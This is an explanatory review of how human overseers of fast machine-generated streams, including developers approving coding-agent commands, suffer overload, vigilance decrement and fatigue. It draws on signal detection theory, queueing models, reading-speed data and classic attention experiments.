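# Cognitive fatigue and attentional overload in people who monitor fast-changing machine-generated information

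## What monitoring a machine-generated stream asks of a person

In monitoring, a person, called the overseer, watches what a machine produces and steps in when something is wrong. Nurses monitor bedside alarms, security analysts monitor alerts about possible break-ins and, more recently, programmers monitor AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A signal is an item that the overseer is supposed to detect and act on, and in most streams signals are rare. Psychologists have studied monitoring since 1943, when the British Air Force asked Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

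A programmer who gives a bug to a coding agent has a small version of this monitoring job. The agent searches the project, reads and edits files, and runs commands, while a log of these actions scrolls up the screen. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, generally run without approval. In Manual mode, the agent stops for permission before most other commands. A typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") next to the command, `npm test`. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and skip future prompts for that kind of command, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse.

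In auto mode, an automated check reviews the actions in the user's place. This mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though the company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Manual mode remains the clearer example because a person does every part of the job.

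### Noticing, understanding, judging, acting

The psychologist Christopher Wickens described human information processing as a chain that runs from the senses through perception and memory to a decision and a response. *Operators' Load Monitoring and Management* sets out this model for machine operators. Applied to the programmer, the model gives four steps that make different demands.

Noticing a change takes eyesight and selective attention. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, a study of a simulated intubation, predicts what share of their time people spend looking at each part of a scene from four factors: how much it stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how often they expect it to change, and how much it matters to the task. A warning in the same grey type as two hundred routine log lines doesn't stand out much, and a file inside a closed panel takes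 extra effort to look at.

Understanding the change takes working memory, the small store of information a person is currently using, and long-term memory, which supplies the background. `npm test` means little unless the programmer remembers what the test script does in this project and what the agent changed ten minutes ago.

Judging means comparing what the command would do with what the programmer wanted, and deciding whether any doubt justifies an objection. It uses working memory again, along with expertise and some willingness to make an effort.

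To act, a person has to choose a response and take the time to carry it out. Approving takes one keypress, but refusing can take much more work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer says that an agent that has gone wrong does not get back on track when corrected, so the developer has to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

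How much these steps interfere with each other depends on which account of mental resources is right. *A multidisciplinary approach of workload assessment in real-job situations* contrasts two accounts. In the older one, all mental work draws on a single pool of effort, so any demanding task leaves less for every other. Wickens instead proposed several pools, divided by stage of processing, by verbal or spatial content, and by sense. On that view, a programmer would struggle to read a log while composing a message, because both tasks are verbal and load working memory. A spoken alert would compete less with visual tasks.

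An overseer has situation awareness when they know what a system is doing, what that means and what it is likely to do next. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* summarises the standard account, which calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. The programmer perceives that the agent has edited a configuration file, comprehends that the tests now run against the live database, and projects that the next test run will wipe customer records. A programmer who stops at perception will probably approve `npm test`, because the command looks like every other test run. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identified attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness.

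*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where people's oversight of a coding agent fails. In the experiment, 36 people completed short Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. This is a seeded test, in which researchers place a known fault in the stream and measure whether the overseer catches it. They obtained usable results for 71 tasks with such faults. In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory check. In 40, the checking addressed a risk raised by the task's requirements, and in 35 it produced evidence that could expose the fault. Participants recognised the fault in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26, and two more faults were fixed by other routes.

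Almost all participants checked something, but they most often went wrong by not checking anything relevant, which is a failure of understanding more than of watchfulness. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it. The tasks were small and most participants had intermediate skill, so the proportions may not carry over to professional work. Success also varied with the fault, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

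### Overload, decrement and fatigue

The failures people describe by saying an overseer "got tired" or "couldn't keep up" have little in common. Overload occurs when a task demands more processing than the person can supply in the time available. If three agents ask for permission while the programmer is still reading a fourth agent's changes, the programmer will answer late, skim, or miss one of the requests. This can happen in the first minute of a shift, and it should ease as soon as the requests slow down.

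The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting signals as time on a monitoring task increases. It can occur even when the stream becomes no faster or harder to follow. A programmer who reads each command properly at ten o'clock might let a bad one through at 10:40. Hemmerich and colleagues report that average group performance usually drops steeply at first and then more slowly, but that individuals often do not follow this curve and some studies find no decline. Rest breaks restore performance at least partly.

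Mental fatigue is a reduced ability or willingness to sustain effort after prolonged mental work, and it outlasts the task. After the agents have finished and the log has stopped changing, a programmer may be unable to face planning tomorrow's work, or may accept the first design that comes to mind. According to *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments*, science has no standard definition of fatigue, and current research tends to treat it as a signal of conflict between the present goal and other possible ones, whereas an earlier view treated it as the depletion of a limited resource.

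The conditions can be roughly told apart by what relieves them. A slower stream relieves overload, a short break should help with a decrement, and fatigue persists into whatever the person does next. The test is imperfect because the conditions worsen one another. For example, a fatigued overseer has less capacity and so becomes overloaded at a slower pace. Terminology also blurs the distinction, because some of the researchers whom Hemmerich and colleagues review call the result of too much demand "active fatigue" and the result of too little "passive fatigue", and use both terms for what happens during the watch itself.

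Sleepiness is a drive to sleep, and sleep relieves it, while fatigue is a need for rest, with or without sleep. Reeve, Sheaves and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the tiredness identification index*, tested whether a questionnaire could separate the two in 6,736 British adults. An eight-item scale did so, although both also loaded on a general factor of tiredness. Higher sleepiness was associated with shorter sleep, and higher fatigue with insomnia. An overseer on a night shift may therefore be sleepy at the start of a watch, before doing any monitoring.

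Boredom comes from monotony. A fully rested person can become bored within minutes, and a more interesting task cures boredom but not fatigue. Burnout takes much longer to develop than a single afternoon of approving commands. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that the person or workplace has not managed successfully, with exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The organisation does not classify burnout as a medical condition.

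Some uses of the word "fatigue" refer to habits that even a well-rested person can show. Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after exposure to many that needed no action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the state in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. A well-rested person can also show automation complacency, which is checking a machine less when it has usually been right, and automation bias, which is following a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself.

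### Measuring how well an overseer detects

An overseer who refuses every command catches all the dangerous ones but is useless, so counting catches is not enough to judge performance. Signal detection theory therefore treats a person's ability to tell signals from other items separately from their readiness to report one. It classifies each decision as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection.

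| | Command is dangerous | Command is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer objects | Hit | False alarm |
| Overseer approves | Miss | Correct rejection |

("Correct rejection" is a confusing name here, because the overseer approves the command and rejects the idea that a signal is present.) The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous commands that the overseer objects to. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless commands that the overseer objects to.

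Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain signal detection theory by supposing that each command gives the overseer some amount of evidence of danger. Harmless commands mostly give a little and dangerous ones mostly give more. The amounts for each group form a bell curve along the same scale, and the two curves overlap. The overseer picks a point on the scale and objects to any command beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the chosen point, measured here from halfway between the peaks. A higher c means the overseer wants more evidence and so objects less often.

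Neither quantity is visible directly, but both follow from H and F, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard guide to working them out:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Larger proportions give positive numbers and smaller ones give negative numbers.

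Suppose an overseer catches 80% of dangerous commands and objects to 10% of harmless ones. z(0.80) is 0.84, from a table of the bell curve. In a McMaster University teaching page that uses the same false-alarm rate, 10% of the curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so by symmetry z(0.10) is −1.28. Then d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The peaks are a little over two standard deviations apart, and the overseer leans slightly towards approval. With no lean (c = 0), the same person would catch about 86% of the dangerous commands and object to about 14% of the harmless ones.

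If the hit rate falls to 60% by mid-afternoon and false alarms fall too, to 3%, then d′ is 2.13 and c is 0.81. The overseer can still tell dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as before, but has become much more reluctant to object. If false alarms instead rise to 24%, d′ is 0.96 and c is 0.23. The overseer is then as reluctant as before, but less than half as able to tell the commands apart. A manager who looked only at the hit rate would see the same decline in both cases. A reminder of the harm a missed command can do might help the reluctant overseer, but would do little for the other, who needs a clearer display or a rest.

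Skinner and Giesbrecht point out a problem that affects much of the research. If people make almost no false alarms to begin with, the rate has no room to fall, and the two kinds of decline cannot be told apart. Overseers who approve nearly everything produce this kind of record. The theory also assumes that all the evidence lies on one scale, with curves of constant width, an assumption that does not fit a four-hundred-line code change very well.

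### Event rate, signal rate and time on task

Three quantities describe most monitoring jobs. The event rate is how many items the stream presents per minute. The signal rate is how many important items, or signals, it presents per minute. Time on task is how long the person has been watching.

In one laboratory task that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend, people watch a continuous run of images, 90% of which last 800 milliseconds and 10% of which last 1,120, and must respond only to the longer ones. They see about 72 images a minute, of which about 7 require a response. Their performance declines within three minutes.

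The signal rate affects the share of objections that are justified, even when sensitivity and criterion stay the same. If the overseer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms reviews a thousand commands, ten of them dangerous, they catch eight, miss two and object to 99 harmless ones, so only about one objection in thirteen is justified.

Permission prompts arrive slowly by laboratory standards. Anthropic puts the load at "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, and 240 over eight hours would be one every two minutes. But the count is misleading because the prompts are so unlike the items on a radar screen. A radar echo is brief and looks much like other echoes, and the operator knows beforehand what to look for. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* explains that researchers call this a sensory task and distinguish it from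 a cognitive task, in which the signal differs from other items in its meaning. They also separate tasks in which the signal is visible in the item itself from those in which the person must compare the item with something held in memory. Monitoring agent output is a cognitive task that relies heavily on memory.

The stream is also varied. The agent chooses its commands as it works, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes, so nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance. The overseer has to check both the code the agent writes and the actions it takes along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, treats these as separate targets, since an agent can produce sound code and still run something it should not have in the same session.

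Sometimes no signal appears on the screen until the overseer produces it. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's billing code ignored refunds, but running the supplied example showed nothing wrong. To find the fault, participants had to read the code closely or think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero. Participants who recognised a hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

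The programmer does have one advantage over the radar operator, because an agent at a permission prompt waits for an answer. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that control over the pace of a task can improve vigilance. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, most of them daily users of agents and 12 of them employees of the researchers' own company. These developers rarely followed an agent's work as it happened. When they did, they glanced over the log or took an unusually long run as a hint that something was wrong. They mostly checked the finished code, which was hard because there was a lot of it, they had not written it, and they had to reread it after every correction.

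## What happens when information arrives faster than a person can process it

While an agent waits for permission, other things still need its overseer's attention, such as a second agent, an alarm, or code that a third agent finished an hour ago. These items form a queue. Queueing theory, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, provides a way to estimate how long the queue gets and when it becomes unmanageable.

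### The overseer as a server with a queue

If an item takes two minutes to review, one person can clear 30 an hour. If 40 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 items are waiting, or two hours and forty minutes of work. The overseer's utilisation is the arrival rate multiplied by the review time. Here it is 80 minutes of work for every 60 minutes available, or 133%.

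*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI output in organisations. The supervisory load is the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs, so growth in the two compounds. If a team's agents produce 50% more changes and each takes 20% longer to check, the load rises by 80%.

Many security teams already receive more alerts than they can handle. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take nearly 19 people a full eight-hour shift.

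Trouble starts well before 100%, though. The simplest queue model, M/M/1, has one reviewer who takes items in order of arrival. Items arrive at random moments, independently of each other, and review times vary so that most are short and a few are long. If λ is the arrival rate, μ the rate at which the reviewer can clear items, and ρ = λ/μ the utilisation, then the average wait before a review begins is

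ρ / (μ − λ)

With μ at 30 an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

Going from 18 arrivals an hour to 27 makes the wait six times as long, even though the overseer still has six free minutes in every hour. This happens because random arrivals come in clumps, and the overseer can't use quiet periods to review items that haven't arrived yet. An 18-minute wait may not matter for a code change, but if a command is already deleting files, reviewing it that late is effectively the same as missing it.

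Each of the model's assumptions fails somewhere in practice. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the review of AI output, in which the wait also depends on how much review times vary:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. It equals 1 in the M/M/1 queue. If every item took exactly two minutes, c² would be 0 and the waits in the table would halve. If nine items in ten took one minute and the tenth took eleven, the average would still be two minutes, but c² would be 2.25, and at 27 arrivals an hour the wait would rise from 18 minutes to 29. A manager who tracked only the average review time would miss this increase.

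Arrivals are not independent either. One fault can set off many alarms, and agents that start together often finish together, so real queues can be worse than the formula suggests. But agents that stop at permission prompts limit the queue. Four agents that each wait for an answer can have at most four requests outstanding, and a slow overseer then leaves agents idle.

The least realistic assumption is that the overseer spends the same time on an item however many others are waiting. People speed up and check less. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and decides how long to check it. Checking delays everything else in the queue, so it costs more when the queue is congested. A reviewer who keeps the total cost as low as possible will check a draft only if its estimated chance of error is above

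θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of taking up reviewer time, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the harm that an escaped error does. The same reviewer stops checking once the remaining risk has come down to that threshold.

In one worked case, risky drafts become more common and checking them takes up more of the reviewer's time. The probability of error below which the reviewer accepts a draft unchecked then rises from about 11% to about 33%, so a draft with a one-in-four chance of error now passes without a check. A draft with an even chance of error gets about 13 minutes of checking, down from 46. These numbers are calculated for an ideal reviewer, and nobody has observed them in an office. They show that review can become less thorough as drafts get worse, even if the reviewer is neither tired nor biased, and telling such a reviewer to be more careful would lengthen the queue.

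Skipped checks also create work later. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI's version takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases the review misses an error, which takes a further two hours and twenty minutes to repair on average. Using the AI still takes less human time per task, 51 minutes on average. Yet when one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with the AI and 33 without it, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks queued behind it. The AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours.

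### Reading speed and machine output

Two minutes an item is an assumption, but researchers have measured reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read 175 to 300.

AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists the speeds of current models in tokens per second, with a range for models that run at several settings. Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, count 0.75 words to a token, and on that basis the models compare with Brysbaert's average reader as follows:

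| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of average reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50–67 | 2,250–3,000 | 9–13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–94 | 3,500–4,200 | 15–18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89–99 | 4,000–4,500 | 17–19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 156–235 | 7,000–10,600 | 29–44 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 300 |

Training a person to read faster would not close the gap. *Does reading speed matter?*, from the Center for Educational Progress, reports that the fastest reading with comprehension that researchers have confirmed in a laboratory is about 800 words a minute, with words shown one at a time in the same place so the eyes did not have to move. Developers, meanwhile, pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price.

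The speeds in the table apply only while a model is delivering its answer, and a single model can be silent for a long time between answers. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting took more than ten minutes to begin its answer and about five seconds to deliver it. At that speed, five seconds produces roughly 375 words, which take a minute and a half to read. An overseer can therefore keep up with the answers of one such model, but may fall behind when several agents deliver at once or when the display also shows the reasoning that fills those ten minutes. Conklin and colleagues say that reasoning traces in security work arrive faster than any human can read them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same point about agents' intermediate actions in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Neither paper measures this, but the speeds in the table make it plausible.

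The style of AI writing hardly affects the comparison. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared predicted reading times for human texts and AI rewrites of them. The AI versions were predicted to take 1.6% longer per word but were slightly shorter, so the totals were nearly the same, at 115.6 seconds for the AI text and 117.1 for the human text.

Checking a text takes longer than reading it for the gist. Brysbaert describes a 1982 experiment in which the reading researcher Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute. Participants judged whether certain cues were related to the passage and estimated how much of it they had understood. The share they understood fell as the speed rose, but because they were also shown more text, the amount they understood per minute kept rising until about 300 words a minute and then fell. Someone who wants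 the gist of a long report should therefore read quite fast and accept some losses. An overseer looking for one bad line needs to understand as much of the text as possible, and that share was highest at slow speeds.

In one of the few experiments on streamed AI text, Xiao and Yang asked 100 people to read a bedtime story and an explanation of an economic concept, both written by an AI model, as the words appeared on the screen. At each pause, participants asked for a faster or slower stream until the speed felt right. They preferred a slower stream for the economics passage. In a further experiment with 200 people and ten passages, an AI model's difficulty ratings correlated closely with the preferred speeds (0.955).

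The size of the difference in the first experiment is hard to trust. Xiao and Yang excluded participants who preferred a faster stream for economics than for the story, reasoning that they were probably not paying attention. This removed the people who would have counted against the result. The experiment also measured comfort without testing comprehension, and comfort may be a poor guide for an overseer. The curve that Xiao and Yang fitted to their data implies that one reader in a hundred would like the economics passage at more than 700 words a minute, over twice the upper limit of Brysbaert's normal range.

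### Limits on seeing and remembering

An overseer whose average load is bearable can still miss things, because some limits apply from one moment to the next.

People often miss a signal that comes soon after another one. *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function* describes the usual experiment, in which characters appear one after another in the same spot for a tenth of a second each. Most are digits, but two are letters that the observer has to remember. People typically report the first letter more than 85% of the time, but they miss the second as much as 60% more often. This "attentional blink" is strongest 200 to 300 milliseconds after the first letter and fades by about 500, although people often catch a letter that immediately follows the first. Another review, *Visual attention*, puts the impaired period at 200 to 600 milliseconds.

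In the original attentional blink experiment by Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell in 1992, people who could ignore the first target detected the later item about 90% of the time, regardless of when it appeared, so the eyes are not the cause of the blink. Grassi and Toffalini (2020), in *Two replications of Raymond, Shapiro, and Arnell (1992), The Attentional Blink*, repeated the experiment in two countries and found a blink of similar size and duration, with some differences in its timing and in overall accuracy.

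At 94 tokens a second, a log gains a ten-word line about every seventh of a second, so if two warnings were two lines apart, the second would arrive during the attentional blink. A log is easier to follow than the items in the experiment, because each line stays visible until others push it off the screen. A status message that the next message overwrites is much closer to the experiment.

People also fail to see large changes in a scene they are looking at. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with an altered copy, for example with an object missing or in another colour. Each view lasted 240 milliseconds, with an 80-millisecond blank screen between views. Although observers were searching for the change, they took about 5 seconds on average to find changes to the main objects and about 11 seconds to find changes elsewhere. Without the blank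 screen they needed about one second. A change normally produces a small flicker that draws the eye, and the blank screen hides it by making the whole picture flicker. A dashboard that redraws every panel when it refreshes can also hide a change, and so can looking away to answer a message.

Movement also limits how many items a person can follow. In *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), Pylyshyn and Storm showed observers ten identical crosses, flashed up to five to mark them as targets, and then moved all ten unpredictably for several seconds. When one item flashed at the end, observers had to say whether it was a target. With five targets, they were right roughly 85% of the time. In *How Many Objects Can You Track?* (2007), Alvarez and Franconeri found that the limit depends on speed. People could follow up to eight slow objects but only one very fast one, although psychologists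 had long treated four or five as a fixed maximum. An overseer can therefore follow fewer items as they speed up, which is a problem if the display also gets busier. The finding applies most directly to radar and drone displays, and less directly to a list of agents, which does not move around the screen and which the overseer can reread.

People have to reread the list because working memory holds so little. In *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions*, Luck and Vogel (1997) showed people between one and twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second. The squares reappeared after 900 milliseconds, and in half the trials one had changed colour. People were almost perfect at telling whether a colour had changed with up to three squares, and got steadily worse from four onwards.

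The hit rate H and false-alarm rate F from such an experiment give an estimate of how many items a person held. Suppose there are N squares. If the changed square is one that the person remembers, they notice the change. If it is not, they guess "changed" at the rate F. Working backwards from the hit rate gives

items held = N(H − F)/(1 − F)

A person who is tested on eight squares and scores 55% hits and 10% false alarms is estimated to hold four of them in memory. Conklin and colleagues also put the limit at about four chunks when people cannot rehearse. A chunk is a group of things remembered as one, so an experienced programmer may hold "the login code" as one item where a beginner holds six file names.

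Researchers disagree about what happens when a person tries to remember a fifth item. One view is that memory has a few slots and doesn't store anything beyond them. Bays and Husain (2008), in *Dynamic Shifts of Limited Working Memory Resources in Human Vision*, argued that people spread a limited resource over everything they try to remember, so each extra item makes their memory of the others less precise. An overseer following too many tasks would forget one entirely if the slot view is right, but would remember all of them vaguely if Bays and Husain are right. Conklin and colleagues state that exceeding the limit "collapses processing rather than slowing it". Luck and Vogel's results seem less dramatic, since accuracy fell gradually with more squares.

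### What overloaded people do

The American psychologist James Grier Miller (1960), in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology*, listed seven ways in which people and organisations respond when too much information comes in. Most have an obvious counterpart in the oversight of AI agents:

| Response | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves some requests unread |
| Error | Reads a command wrongly and approves it |
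| Queuing | Lets requests wait until there is time |
| Filtering | Reads only commands that delete something |
| Approximation | Judges a change by its summary |
| Multiple channels | Shares the requests with a colleague |
| Escape | Turns the prompts off or walks away |

Miller tested the list by having people press buttons to match arrows on a screen as the arrows came faster. At moderate speeds they tried most of the responses open to them, and at the highest speeds they relied mainly on omission. Matching arrows takes no judgement, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people take shortcuts in harder work.

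Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) studied a task closer to review in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*. Participants chose between gambles on a computer that revealed one piece of information at a time, which let the researchers record what each person looked at. With 25 seconds per choice, people mostly sped up and became a little more selective. With 15 seconds, they also switched from weighing up each gamble as a whole to comparing all the gambles on one feature at a time, such as the most likely outcome.

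Outside the laboratory, *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and Its Impact on Social Contagions* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf, 2014) modelled Twitter users as queues and estimated their behaviour from the times at which they received and forwarded messages. The faster messages came in, the less effect each one had, and users also changed which sources they prioritised. This pattern is what one would expect from Miller's list, though an overseer might take longer to show it than a Twitter user, who has no duty to read everything.

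People who oversee coding agents approximate in much the same way. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save a great deal of reading, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the fault, and a developer relying on them has no way to notice either problem.

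Queueing is easier for other people to detect than omission or approximation. A manager can see that 80 requests are waiting and assign another reviewer, but omission and approximation can leave a record of prompt approvals that looks just like good work. An organisation that measures its overseers by response time will therefore push them to omit or approximate rather than let requests queue.

People who filter information for one thing can miss another, even when they are experts and not in a hurry. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths (nodules). The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a nodule, to one set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. An overseer who scans a log for deletions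 may likewise look directly at a line recording that customer data was sent to an outside address without noticing it.

Under stress, people's attention can narrow involuntarily. In *Perceptual Narrowing during Simulated Pressure-Chamber Exposure*, Weltman, Smith and Egstrom (1971) put people in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were undergoing a simulated dive, although the pressure never changed. Participants did a visual task in front of them while reporting lights at the edge of their vision. They did as well as a comparison group on the central task but missed more lights. The tasks were no harder, so the cause was anxiety, and the result does not show that a high workload alone would have the same effect.

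In real emergencies, stress and workload usually rise together. Conklin and colleagues describe a scenario in which a submarine technician runs the combat systems and also watches a display of security alerts for nearly a thousand networked devices. The technician is busiest when the boat is near the surface, manoeuvring among other vessels or defending itself. An intrusion would do the most damage at those times, when the technician is also most likely to be looking at something else. They have yet to test whether such conditions measurably worsen review.

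## How detection declines with time and with the speed of the stream

Someone who can comfortably keep up with a stream may still miss more of it as a shift goes on. Mackworth's research began because radar observers on aircraft were missing submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, these observers had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well, yet they missed submarines more and more often as a flight went on.

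### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with the Clock Test. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, puts the signal rate at 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so roughly one step in every 100 to 150 was a signal. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a break. The break restored their performance.

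Mackworth's 1948 results showed a modest drop in accuracy of about 10% after the first half-hour, then a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The pointer never sped up and the skips never became harder to see, so having to keep looking for something rare was apparently enough to cause the decline.

Many later experiments found the same pattern. The National Academies cite a 1974 review by Warren Teichner, in which the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it came in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, the decline can start within a few minutes. Teichner's earlier report (1972) covered 37 studies with simple signals and found that the percentage of signals people detected depended mainly on how well they did at the start. Someone who begins a watch badly will probably do worse throughout than someone who begins well and declines.

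*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) also describes early experiments in which people's response times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. Those experiments measured simple reactions, so code review may not slow by the same proportion. But even a small slowdown can greatly increase waiting times when an overseer has a queue. If 27 items arrive each hour and reviews take two minutes on average, the simplest queue model gives an average wait of 18 minutes. If reviews take 5% longer, the average wait doubles to 36 minutes.

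### Three ways to miss more signals

In the earlier worked example, the overseer's hit rate could fall from 80% to about 60% in two ways. A rise in c from 0.22 to about 0.8 also cut false alarms from 10% to 3%, while a fall in d′ from 2.12 to about 1.0 raised them to 24%. Turning the formulas for d′ and c round gives the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F for any other case:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

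Φ is the reverse of z. It takes a point on the bell curve and gives the proportion of the area to its left.

There is a third possibility, which signal detection theory leaves out. The overseer might judge as well as ever but approve a quarter of the commands without reading them. Both rates then lose a quarter of their value, so hits fall to 60% and false alarms to 7.5%. For a thousand commands, ten of them dangerous, the results are:

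| State of the overseer | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands objected to | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 8 | 99 | 1 in 13 |
| Criterion rises | 6 | 31 | 1 in 6 |
| Sensitivity falls | 6 | 233 | 1 in 39 |
| Attention lapses | 6 | 74 | 1 in 13 |

The last three rows have the same number of misses, but different commands get through. An overseer with a higher criterion mostly lets through borderline commands and still objects to flagrant ones. During a lapse, the overseer can approve anything, including a command that deletes the customer database. Lost sensitivity is easier to notice, because the agent keeps stopping for groundless objections.

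A manager can partly tell these conditions apart by the total number of objections, without knowing which commands were dangerous. Nearly all objections concern harmless commands, so the total drops from 107 to 37 if the criterion rises and climbs to 239 if sensitivity falls. Lapses are harder to identify because they reduce the total to 80, which could also result from a slightly higher criterion or an afternoon with fewer commands.

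Lapses can also make an overseer appear less sensitive and more reluctant to respond when neither has changed. For example, if lapses leave the overseer with 60% hits and 7.5% false alarms, the standard calculations give a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.59, which wrongly suggest a change in both. Klein and Feltmate note that in vigilance experiments generally, a period without responses is difficult to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

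Researchers disagreed about which of these changes explains the decrement almost as soon as they applied signal detection theory to it. In 1963, Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to watch a smoothly moving clock hand and report brief pauses, and found that d′ fell. Broadbent and Gregory found instead that the criterion became stricter. In a further experiment, published in 1965, they showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, with some flashes slightly brighter than the rest. People said each time whether they had seen a bright flash and whether they were sure, and again d′ did not fall.

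By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had reviewed several dozen studies and found that the criterion consistently became stricter with time. Sensitivity fell less often, and where the fall was statistically significant, d′ dropped by about 20%. In the running example, a 20% drop would take d′ from 2.12 to 1.70, hits from 80% to 74% and false alarms from 10% to 14%. The overseer in the table whose d′ falls to 1.0 is therefore an extreme case.

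### The speed of the stream

One explanation for the conflicting results was the event rate. Jane Mackworth found that people watching for brighter flashes lost sensitivity when the ordinary flashes came quickly, but not when they came slowly.

Raja Parasuraman proposed that it also mattered whether people could judge each item by itself (a simultaneous task) or had to compare it with a standard held in memory (a successive task). Parasuraman tested this in an experiment with sounds, published in 1979, which Klein and Feltmate describe in detail. In the simultaneous task, people heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone inside one of them. In the successive task, they heard a repeated tone and listened for a slightly louder one. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, and signals about once or twice a minute, respectively, so the proportion of signals was the same at both speeds. If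 signals had come equally often at both speeds, each sound in the faster stream would have been less likely to be a signal, which could itself have lowered detection.

Participants completed three 15-minute blocks and rated their confidence after every sound. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, which suggests that participants became more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group doing the successive task at the fast rate. A second experiment used lights to compare a successive task with two simultaneous ones, and sensitivity again fell only in the successive task.

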